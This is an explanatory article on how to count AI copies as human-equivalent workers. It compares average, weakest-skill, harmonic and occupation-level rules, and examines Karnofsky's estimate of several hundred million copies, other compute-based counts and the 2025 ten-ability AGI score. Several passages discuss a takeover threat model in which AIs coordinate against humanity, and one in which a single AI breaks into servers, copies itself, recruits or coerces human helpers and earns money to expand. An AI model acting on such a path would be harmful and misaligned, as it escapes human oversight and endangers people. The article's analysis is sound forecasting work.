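# What counts as a human-equivalent AI worker: average, weakest-skill and occupation-level definitions

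## Turning a number of copies into a number of workers

A human-equivalent AI worker is a unit of labour equal to the amount of AI work that matches what one person does in the same time. People use it to measure AI systems and human workforces on a single scale, much as horsepower did for steam engines and horses. AI systems do some tasks far faster or better than people and others far worse or not at all, and several defensible methods exist for combining these results into one number. For the same system, these methods can give answers that differ by a factor of ten, and some give zero.

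The number matters most in the argument that AI systems could overpower people without being cleverer than them, if they were about as capable and there were a great many of them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. He estimates that whoever built it could immediately run several hundred million copies, and compares that figure with the world's working-age population. The comparison is fair only if one copy is worth about one worker, which he assumes.

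The raw copy count is the number of copies of a model that the available computing power can run at once, where a copy is one running instance working on its own task. This count depends on chips and software, and it would be enormous even for a chess program. An argument based on the number of AI workers has to convert copies into workers, which requires a judgment about how many human workers each copy is equivalent to.

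### Copies, speed and skill

The conversion has three terms:

workers = raw copy count × speed relative to a human × conversion factor for skill

Speed is the amount of human-paced work a copy does in an hour. The conversion factor is the number of human-equivalent workers one copy counts as, after adjusting for speed. In this calculation, competing definitions of "human-level" are different ways of setting the conversion factor.

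Forecasters often state the first two terms, number of copies and speed, separately. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei describes millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that a leading company will be able to run about one million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company of 200,000 AI researchers, each 50 times faster than a human. Multiplying number by speed gives 50 million workers for the *Compute Forecast* and 10 million for the imaginary company, before any allowance for skill. The systems in all three sources are stipulated to match or beat the best people at the work in question, so the conversion factor is at least one.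 The product still measures labour rather than results, because two research teams may do the same work and a second copy of the same discovery adds almost no value, as *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, points out.

Speed is easy to count twice when converting copies into workers, because an estimate based on total output already includes it. For example, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) divides the tokens (words or fragments of words) that GPT-5 produces in a day, around 19 trillion, by the tokens a person gets through in an eight-hour day. If people think at about 380 words a minute, that is 240,000 tokens each, which gives 80 million workers. But one of GPT-5's tokens may not be worth a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens the model uses on software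 tasks that take people a known amount of time. This method gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two produced a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

That calculation does not include a count of copies. Tokens per day already equal copies multiplied by speed, so multiplying the 7 million by GPT-5's writing speed would count speed twice. Working hours can be double-counted in the same way. A copy that runs around the clock at human pace does three eight-hour workdays in one day, and that factor of three should be counted only once, in the speed term. The 7 million also does not account for skill. Epoch AI restricts the figure to tasks that AIs can already do, and warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees.

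### Jagged profiles

A skill profile lists a system's scores relative to people, one for each task or ability. A system that matched people at everything would score 1 on every line, but real profiles are uneven. Ethan Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 because AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern that had little to do with how hard people find the tasks. Specific examples go out of date quickly, but in late 2025 he could still cite AI's excellent medical diagnosis and its failure at fairly simple visual puzzles.

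*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines jaggedness relative to human abilities. People are also better at some tasks than others, so a system whose strengths and weaknesses match theirs counts as smooth, and only a different pattern counts as jagged. A system that is better than people by the same margin at every task is also smooth (it would score zero on the paper's index of jaggedness), as is one that is worse by the same margin at every task.

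For a smooth system, the three definitions give the same count. If a copy works at half human speed at everything, its average is one half, its weakest skill is one half, any job takes it twice as long, and a million copies do the work of 500,000 people. For a jagged system, the definitions give different counts. A short skill profile also hides some of the jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the unevenness is local, so a model may answer one question correctly and then get a nearly identical one wrong with the same confidence. Each line of a profile is therefore an average over right and wrong answers, and a user often can't tell in advance which one they will get.

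### Rules for reducing a profile to one number

An average rule adds up the scores, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls this property compensability and treats the ordinary average as one of a family of means. A minimum rule uses only the score for the weakest required skill. The harmonic mean falls between the two and comes from calculating how long a whole job takes.

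Occupation-level definitions are based on whether an AI can do whole jobs, or a stated share of all jobs, rather than on its separate abilities. For example, the title of a discussion page on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term for human-level AI that people define differently) as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs".

Each of these definitions can be pass-or-fail or graded. A pass-or-fail definition gives no partial credit to a system that falls short of human level, while a graded one gives a score from zero to full human level, and sometimes above it. "At least human at its weakest skill" is a pass-or-fail minimum rule, and "as good as its weakest skill" is the graded version. The 90% definition is pass-or-fail, though the share of jobs behind it would also work as a graded score. The choice matters a lot for counting workers,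 because under a pass-or-fail definition, copies of a system that fails count as zero workers, however many are running.

### One million copies and a job of five skills

Suppose one million copies do a job made up of five skills, each of which takes a fifth of a human worker's time. The AI works at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.2 times human speed on these skills, so at the fifth it needs five hours to do what a person does in one. Because the scores are speeds, they already include the second term of the formula, and including it again would count it twice. The million is illustrative, not an estimate of how many copies anyone could run. Later sections apply each definition to the same million.

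If the copies are split into five teams of 200,000, one for each skill, the teams do the work of 800,000, 600,000, 400,000, 200,000 and 40,000 people. That adds up to 2.04 million workers, or a plain average of 2.04 workers per copy. Adding the teams' work together makes sense when one kind of output can substitute for another. This is roughly true of earning money, because only the total counts and a copy that earns little from one line of work can make up for it with another.

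But if the outputs could replace one another, all one million copies would work at the first skill, and the count would be 4 million. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues that judging AI by its best performance is right where one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof that is easy to check. The same may be true of some kinds of attack. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that breaking one link of a chain can do great harm, so an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could do substantial harm in the wrong hands.

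Many ability tests don't give scores above the human level. If each score is capped at 1, the first four teams count for 200,000 workers each and the fifth for 40,000, for a total of 840,000. The cap keeps great strengths from hiding a weakness, but it ignores real output. Applied to work, it implies that nobody has a use for more of any skill than a human workforce of the same size would supply.

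Most jobs need skills in set proportions. A company that needs all five skills in equal parts can't use the first team's surplus, and its fifth team, with the output of 40,000 people, supplies enough for only 200,000 complete jobs. This is the minimum rule, which multiplies the million copies by the lowest speed to give 200,000 workers. If the work uses all five skills at every step, the company can't exceed this figure, because a copy can't get ahead on one skill while another lags.

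If the skills are used one after another, the bottleneck can be eased by moving copies to the slow part. One human working day contains a fifth of a day of each skill. A copy completes those fifths in 0.05, 0.067, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 day, or about 1.417 days in total. Dividing one million copies by 1.417 gives about 706,000 workers. The ratio of workers to copies, about 0.706, is the harmonic mean of the five speeds, and it gives the right count for a fixed mix of work done in turn. The copies spend 71% of their time on the fifth skill, so further progress on the other four soon stops helping. Even if copies did those four instantly, the count would be only one million.

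Economists who model automation also disagree about how far tasks can replace one another and how easily labour can move to the slow ones. In *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, bottlenecks are tighter when tasks are harder to substitute or labour is harder to move. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat all tasks as "weak links", each of them essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. In their simulation, faster growth from automation raises output in 2040 by only 4%. They assume weak links and call their numbers very preliminary, so the 4% is better evidence of how much the result depends on that assumption than of what will happen to the economy.

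Neither the minimum rule nor the harmonic mean supports counting the million copies as 800,000 workers on the grounds that the AI equals or beats a person at four skills out of five. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) makes the same point about occupations: when the steps of production depend on one another, the share of steps exposed to AI can be a misleading guide to what happens to the job.

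A pass-or-fail rule that requires human level at every skill gives zero workers, and would still give zero if the fifth speed were 0.9.

### Slow and unable

Now change the fifth speed and leave the rest alone.

| Rule | Fifth skill at 0 | Fifth skill at 0.2 | Fifth skill at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2,000,000 | 2,040,000 | 2,200,000 |
| Average, each score capped at 1 | 800,000 | 840,000 | 1,000,000 |
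| Time to finish the whole mix (harmonic mean) | 0 | about 706,000 | about 1,622,000 |
| Slowest skill (minimum) | 0 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Pass-or-fail, one worker per passing copy | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

If speed at the fifth skill drops to zero, the plain average barely changes, but the harmonic mean and the minimum fall to zero. More copies or more time can make up for slowness, but even a million copies cannot finish a job that requires a skill they all lack. This is true even when the missing skill is a small part of the job. If the fifth skill takes 2% of a human's time and the other four share the rest equally, the harmonic count rises to about 1.64 million workers at a speed of 0.2, but it is still zero at a speed of zero.

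Mollick describes a real case in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are large surveys of medical evidence. The model did about twelve work-years of reviewing in two days, which by volume is the output of well over a thousand reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet they were enough to keep a human expert in the process. They also look easy to close, at least in part, by giving the model an email account. Under the minimum rule, the count of workers can therefore stay at zero for years and then rise sharply when a single gap is closed.

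Because of this leap, the strict rules can register AI capability late, which is a problem for anyone who treats them as the cautious ones. When the fifth skill reaches 1, the pass-or-fail count jumps from zero to a million. By then, the AI is already four times as fast as a person at the first skill, and the harmonic count is 1.6 million. For this reason, Coey calls worst-case performance a lagging indicator, "closer to the opposite of caution".

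A score of 0.2 can also mean that the AI works at human speed but succeeds at only one attempt in five. If checking takes little effort, the AI can retry until it succeeds, which takes five attempts on average, so it is equivalent to an AI working at a fifth of human speed. If nobody can tell the good attempts from the bad, four outputs in five are faulty, and adding copies won't fix this. Whether such an AI is slow at the task or unable to do it therefore depends as much on how well its work can be checked as on the AI itself.

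People can also supply a skill that the AI lacks, so a million copies can sometimes contribute to jobs that a copy working alone couldn't do. If humans supply the fifth skill and the copies do the other four, the copies can do their part of 2.4 million jobs, with 480,000 people doing the rest. The result is the same whether the AI scored 0.2 or zero on the fifth skill. Coey cautions that some messy jobs can't be divided so neatly, and then the weak skill stays bundled with the strong ones. In the takeover argument, these people would have to be willing, deceived or coerced, and Cold Takes lists recruiting human allies among the things a hostile population of AIs could do.

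## Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies

Nick Bostrom and others had argued that an AI far cleverer than people could overpower them. In his 2022 post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky instead considers whether AIs with roughly human abilities would win if they coordinated to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why they would do so for later posts. His answer depends largely on how many of these AIs there would be.

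Karnofsky assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036 and that its developer spends 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) on training it. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. If the developer then spends the same amount of computing on running copies, the result is:

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds of running time

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years. Karnofsky rounds it to 300 million and describes it as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. He puts the world's working-age population at 65% of 7.9 billion, or about 5 billion, so the copies would equal about 6% of it. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. He treats this number of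 copies as a starting point, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same chips.

The calculation gives a total running time, and the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the hardware gets through it. Machines that took a year to train the system could run 317 million copies at once. *Counting AGIs*, a review of estimates like this one, assumes that training takes 100 days, and machines that fast could run about 1.16 billion copies. *Counting AGIs* also includes the factor of three for running around the clock. Karnofsky leaves that factor out, and including it would turn his 317 million copies into about 950 million workers at human pace.

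### Cotra's report

Both inputs come from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The report, nicknamed "Bio Anchors", estimates the computing needed for transformative AI from biological quantities such as the computing power of a human brain. Karnofsky describes it as a bounding exercise. To make his example concrete, he reads it as predicting that one giant training run will produce one system, though the report doesn't predict this.

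He also departs from Cotra's central estimates by assuming a tenth of the computing power per copy and a training run ten times larger than the one she expected to be affordable in 2036. He says that using her central assumptions throughout would give an even larger count, though at a later date. But raising only the computing power per copy to her 10^15 FLOP per second cuts the count to 32 million. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, judged in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software.

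*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's post, calculates that his 10^30 FLOP training run would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of yearly world output. Cotra expected developers to be willing to spend about $100 billion on a single run by 2040, so computing would have to become at least 100 times cheaper to fit that budget. The size of the run looks less far-fetched than the price. *Counting AGIs* uses an Epoch AI projection in which the largest possible run before 2030 is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, a fifth of Karnofsky's figure.

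### The definition behind the count

Karnofsky's system can do "more-or-less the same intellectual tasks as a human", and "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". The word "anything" makes this close to a minimum rule, under which the system has to reach human level at every remote task, and excellent programming can't make up for an inability to negotiate a contract. "More-or-less" allows some gaps, but Karnofsky doesn't say how many or how large.

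The definition is also pass-or-fail. Karnofsky assumes that each copy of a system that passes counts as one worker, and he gives no conversion factor for a system that fails. A footnote in Cold Takes allows for fewer copies of a larger model, or more copies of a smaller one, as long as their total productivity is at least that of several hundred million human-like copies. This adjusts for model size but not for uneven skills.

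It is also unclear which human he has in mind, and *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* criticises the post for never defining "human-level" in terms of tasks. A factor of 1 is fair if a copy can do what one typical remote worker can do, but too low if it can do what any remote worker can do, because it would then have the skills of a lawyer, an accountant and a chip designer combined. Karnofsky leans towards the more generous reading when he suggests that the copies might have the skills of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists and quantitative traders, since most of the 5 billion people he compares them with don't have those skills.

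According to *Counting AGIs*, Cotra's report discusses both "unbalanced programs", which have uneven abilities, and AIs that could take over a remote worker's job. Karnofsky's simplified example uses only the second idea.

### If a copy is worth less than a worker

A lower conversion factor shrinks the count in proportion. The table's last column shows how long hardware growth would take to make up the loss if the stock of chips tripled every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power grew at that rate in 2025, but that rate may not continue.

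| Conversion factor | Workers | Share of working-age population | Years of growth to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 million | 6.3% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 32 million | 0.63% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 million | 0.063% | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 317,000 | 0.006% | 6.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | never |

Even at a factor of 0.01, AI workers would outnumber the US armed forces. But Karnofsky's stated worry is an AI population "in the same ballpark" as humanity's, or larger. His starting number is already about 25 times smaller than the human population, so he relies on the copies multiplying to reach that size.

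To pay for their own growth, the copies have to earn more than they cost to run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. An AI with those running costs could therefore be 5 to 100 times less productive and still break even, a conversion factor of 0.2 to 0.01. The real threshold is probably higher, because millions of copies selling the same service would drive down its price.

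Karnofsky's conclusion may not depend on a large starting number of copies. In an appendix to the Cold Takes post, he considers a world that limits human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers, where a single AI could still break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few human allies and earn money to expand. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* also finds a takeover plausible without hundreds of millions of copies. It argues that probably no organisation could find useful work for that many newcomers within a year, since a manager given just a million new staff would first need job descriptions and a hierarchy.

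So the argument can survive copies that are much slower or less productive than people, but a missing skill is a more serious problem. If Karnofsky's 317 million copies were like the AI in the five-skill example, whose weakest skill runs at 0.2 of human speed, they would count as 224 million workers by the time they need for the whole job, or 63 million by the minimum rule. If the weakest skill were at zero, both counts would be zero. The lone AI in his appendix would have the same problem, because it has to do everything itself until it finds allies.

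However, an AI that counts as zero workers under Karnofsky's definition might be just as dangerous as one that passes his test. The definition requires more skills than his conclusion does, because remote work includes many jobs that a takeover wouldn't need. For example, an AI would fail the test if it were very bad at teaching piano remotely.

*Counting AGIs* scores a model's "capabilities per token", which can be above 1 in some fields and below 1 in others, and treats the model as AGI if the average is about 1. A score of 0.001 means the model needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person to do the same work. This should reduce the count of AGIs by a factor of 1,000, but the post's formula divides by the score instead of multiplying by it, so a worse model would produce a higher count. The score also treats every weakness as slowness that more computing can overcome, so it cannot represent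 a skill the model lacks.

### Whether training stays so much more expensive than running

Karnofsky's count is the computing needed to train a model divided by the computing needed to run it, so it is large only if training takes vastly more. In a discussion of the Cold Takes post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that this gap would keep widening. A larger model takes more computing to train and to run, in roughly the same proportion, so the ratio depends on the amount of training data and not on the model's size. A developer who uses as much computing to run a model as to train it gets about as much text out as went in, give or take a factor of ten. The commenter thought language data could grow by at most another 100 to 1,000 times. After that, more computing would improve the text but would not increase the number of copies that could be run with the computing used for training.

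*Counting AGIs* puts the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP and the compute needed to run it at 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The training compute would therefore be enough to generate about 900 billion tokens. At Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens per human working day, and 250 working days a year, that equals the thinking 15,000 people do in a year. With 100 to 1,000 times more training data, the figure would be 1.5 to 15 million people, far fewer than Karnofsky's 317 million.

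The commenter was still persuaded by most of the argument, because another internet's worth of text from a human-level model would be a very big deal. The commenter gave a 30% chance that reusing data many times, or generating it artificially, would make a big difference in getting past the limit, and thought the odds were better if developers moved towards training models by trial and error in simulations, which can keep supplying new data.

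### Amodei's millions of instances

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay describes fewer copies, each much faster and more capable. Amodei requires the system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner "across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. "Most" is weaker than Karnofsky's "anything", and Amodei doesn't say how bad the system may be in the other fields. But he also says that it has every interface available to a person working virtually, and that it outperforms the most capable humans at everything it does through them. Taken literally, this is a minimum rule over remote work with a far higher bar than Karnofsky's, and it removes most of the leeway that "most" allows.

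Like Karnofsky, Amodei gets his count by assuming that the hardware used for training is reused to run copies. He bases it on the clusters that companies were projected to have by about 2027. Two million copies at 10 times human speed would do the work of 20 million people, and five million at 100 times would do the work of 500 million. He warns that slow software and the physical world may slow the copies down, so the full speedup wouldn't apply to every task. He then imagines a country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. If the tenfold speed comes on top of the 50 million, as his wording suggests, they would equal 500 million workers at human speed, not counting their greater ability.

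### What existing hardware could run

Estimates based on real systems are smaller. *Counting AGIs* describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same method to GPT-4. The computers that trained it could produce about 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second for each human equivalent.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run models at about 10^25 FLOP a day. At Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP per second per copy, this would support about 1.2 million copies at once. At 10^15, it would support about 100,000. Epoch AI's median estimate from counting tokens was 7 million workers on the same hardware, so the choice of method can change the count by a factor of 70.

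*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) is a rough worldwide estimate published on a personal blog. It starts from the equivalent of 6 million Nvidia H200 chips in early 2026 and assigns 60% of them to running models. That is enough for 450,000 eight-chip machines, each able to run about 15 copies at 100 tokens per second, or about 6.8 million copies in all. The post compares this total with a billion knowledge workers, of which it is about 0.7%. But it assumes that each digital employee works 40 hours a week, while the chips can run for all 168. If the copies worked in shifts, the same hardware could support about 28 million.

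A calculation from chip speeds gives a similar range. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and the H200 has the same peak speed. At that speed, one chip could run 20 of Karnofsky's copies, and 6 million chips could run 120 million. Epoch AI assumes that chips running models reach only about 5% to 30% of their peak speed in practice, which reduces the total to between 6 and 36 million.

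None of these hardware figures includes a conversion factor for skill. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* suggests one for each type of work. It puts a copy's output at 10 to 100 times a human's for code and documents, without giving supporting measurements, and at no more than one human's for work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software. For the desktop figure, it cites the OSWorld test, on which the best AI agent completed 72.7% of tasks and people completed 72.4%, and a related study in which agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. By these factors, the same 6.8 million copies could do the work of up to 680 million people writing code and reports, but no more than 6.8 million people filling in forms.

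## The 2025 definition of AGI by ten cognitive abilities, and the dispute over averaging them

The hardware counts don't adjust for skill, and a score that rates an AI as a percentage of a person looks like a ready way to do so. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) proposed such a score. Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and his 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Such a system would score 100%, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

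If that score were a conversion factor, a million copies of GPT-5 would count as 570,000 workers. Whether the score can be used this way depends on what its points measure and how the total combines them.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from factor analysis. Researchers give many people many different mental tests, find which scores tend to rise and fall together, and treat each group of scores as the sign of one underlying ability. The theory places dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, under broad ones, such as working memory, and a single general factor, g, above them all. Since around 2000, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have moved towards this scheme.

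CHC theory gives the list a firmer basis than a computer scientist's guess at what intelligence consists of, but the theory is derived from differences between people. If almost everyone does something equally well, their scores hardly vary and factor analysis can't identify it as an ability, even though an AI might lack it.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten, each worth 10 points out of 100.

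| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Words, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting | 0 | 7 |
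| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently and without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, sums, reaction times, using a mouse | 3 | 3 |
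| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The equal weights are partly meant to reward breadth, and they also reflect uncertainty about which abilities matter most in an AI. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests well, but "A Definition of AGI" notes that this need not be true of AI systems.

### How a system earns its points

The battery, as psychologists call a set of tests, describes tasks and gives examples rather than fixing a list of questions, and it often names an existing test with a pass mark. Anyone can do the grading by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and the authors accept that different graders may reach different totals.

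Most points are all-or-nothing. The four points for not making things up require an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with internet search switched off, so a system that invents 6% of its answers scores zero, as does one that invents 60%. Points for finding rules come from Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out what completes a pattern. A system takes the test once in words and once in pictures. Each time, it gets no points below the 50th percentile of human scores, one point from the 50th and two from the 90th, for a maximum of four points in total.

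Other rules limit how much strong results can add to the score. An AI earns both points for science with top marks in any two of physics, chemistry and biology at the level of Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. A third subject adds nothing, because the authors want to test for decent knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject.

The human standard also varies from test to test. A system has to match a typical well-educated adult on speed and fluency, but full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, which many graduates have never studied or have forgotten. *A Definition of AGI* says that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area tested, and that a college degree is not enough. But it gives no human scores for the whole battery. If typical graduates scored 80%, GPT-5's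 57% would be about seven-tenths of their level.

### GPT-5's missing 43 points

GPT-5's total was 58% in the first version of the paper, which gave it 5 points for working memory. The detailed scores for working memory add up to 4, so the corrected total is 57%.

Of the 43 points it lost, 16 were for visual and auditory tasks, including six for holding images and sounds in working memory. It could transcribe noisy speech as well as people, but it failed the tests of rhythm and musical judgment. It lost another seven points for speed. It read, wrote and did arithmetic quickly enough, but it was slow with images and sound, and time spent "thinking" before an easy answer counted against it.

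Long-term memory storage accounts for ten more points. In these tests, a grader tells the system something, such as a phone number, a short story or a procedure for cleaning up a dataset. After the system has had two days' to a week's worth of other experiences, the grader opens a new session with external tools switched off and asks the system to recall it. GPT-5 scored zero on every part, as GPT-4 had. It had gained a great deal of knowledge in training but couldn't add to it by working.

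Users compensate for this by putting everything the model needs into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to cover for a weakness. They argue that long contexts are expensive to run and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also say that search tools similarly cover for unreliable recall.

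These scores are now dated. The paper's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they don't show how many gaps newer models have closed. By late 2025, models were already passing some of the thresholds. For example, full marks for visual reasoning require more than 80% on CharXiv, a test of reading charts, and passes on several other tests. According to figures Fourati reproduces, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on CharXiv, while GPT-5.1 scored 69.5%.

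### Abilities and jobs

GPT-5's score of 57% measures its cognitive abilities, not the share of human work it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". They leave out physical skills and economically valuable specialised know-how, and they say the score doesn't directly predict automation. They contrast their definition with one that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used, an AI that can make $100 billion in profit, and point out that the iPhone makes billions without anyone calling it generally intelligent.

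An AI's score can understate or overstate the share of jobs it can do. An AI could do all of a bookkeeper's work and still lose points because it can't keep a musical beat. An AI that scored 100% might not know how to draft a patent or design a chip, because the battery doesn't test either skill. It could probably learn, as a well-educated new employee does, because learning and retaining new things is one of the ten abilities. GPT-5's zero for memory storage therefore matters more for work than that ability's ten-point weight suggests.

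"A Definition of AGI" treats the ability to replace human labour as a separate milestone from AGI, along with several kinds of dangerous AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

### An average that requires everything

Below 100%, the score works as an average rule, so ten points gained in mathematics make up for ten lost in memory. But no ability can earn more than ten points, so reaching 100% requires full marks on all ten. The definition of AGI, which requires 100%, is therefore a minimum rule that a system passes or fails on its weakest ability.

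The dispute is about partial scores. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage, they say, and this form of "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

### Fourati's generalized mean

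Fourati agrees about the weakest part and wants the total score to reflect it. He argues that a generally intelligent system needs "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every area. He points out that in people, weak working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning. But people's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so this evidence includes few examples of a profile as uneven as GPT-5's.

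His alternative uses the generalized mean, a single formula that covers several kinds of average. For scores s₁ to sₙ, it is:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it there. The table shows the effect on a system with two scores, 100 and 25, and on GPT-5, using the 58% profile that Fourati worked from.

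| Exponent | Kind of mean | Scores of 100 and 25 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 62.5 | 58 |
| 0 | Geometric | 50 | 16 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 40 | 0 |
| Minus infinity | Minimum | 25 | 0 |

A smooth system would get the same result in every row, so the gap between the rows is a measure of jaggedness.

Fourati considers the minimum too strict to track progress, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. He plots the generalized mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve. This area score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The imaginary system with nine perfect abilities and no memory storage would score about 38%, compared with an ordinary average of 90%.

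These numbers depend largely on the choice of range. Because GPT-5 has a zero among its ability scores, its means at negative exponents are close to zero, and the negative half of Fourati's range adds almost nothing to its total. GPT-5 would score about 46% if the range ran from 0 to 1, and about 12% if it ran from −3 to 1.

Fourati defends the area score by arguing that it agrees better than the average with difficult reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's area score of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its area score of 7%. But scores on both tests depend on how hard the designers made the questions, and neither test measures the distance from human ability in the way the battery tries to. The comparison also covers only two models, with a different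 test for each, so the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

### What a zero does to the result

A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a floor of 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The result then depends heavily on the floor. If one of the ten scores is zero, each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth.

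GPT-5's geometric mean also depends on which scale the floor applies to. Fourati reports 16%, which is correct if scores run from 0 to 1, as they do in his appendix. His main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which makes the same floor a hundred times smaller relative to human ability and lowers GPT-5's geometric mean to about 10%.

The test battery doesn't support a floor as low as one in a million. The lowest score above zero for an ability is one point out of ten, so a zero means only that the system passed none of the tests. A floor of 1% of human level would be at least as reasonable and would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39% and its area score to 36%.

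Fourati also raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% of human level, leaves the other scores unchanged and calls the result "GPT-6?". The next table applies the same change to the corrected 57% profile, keeping his floor on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column instead shows GPT-5 without that change, but with memory storage and retrieval counted as one ability out of nine, with a score of 20%.

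| Measure | GPT-5 as scored | Storage raised to 30% | Storage and retrieval merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 | 61 |
| Area score | 23 | 54 | 54 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 54 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 | 46 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The repair adds three points to the ordinary average but 31 to the area score. Fourati sees this as a virtue, because it shows developers which gap to work on. A modest improvement in lasting memory could well be worth more than three points. However, most of the jump comes from raising the memory score above zero. Going from 30% to 60% would add only about four more points to the geometric mean.

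The merged column is more of a problem for the stricter measures, because it produces nearly the same rise without any change in the AI. The merger is also plausible, since many accounts of CHC theory treat long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability.

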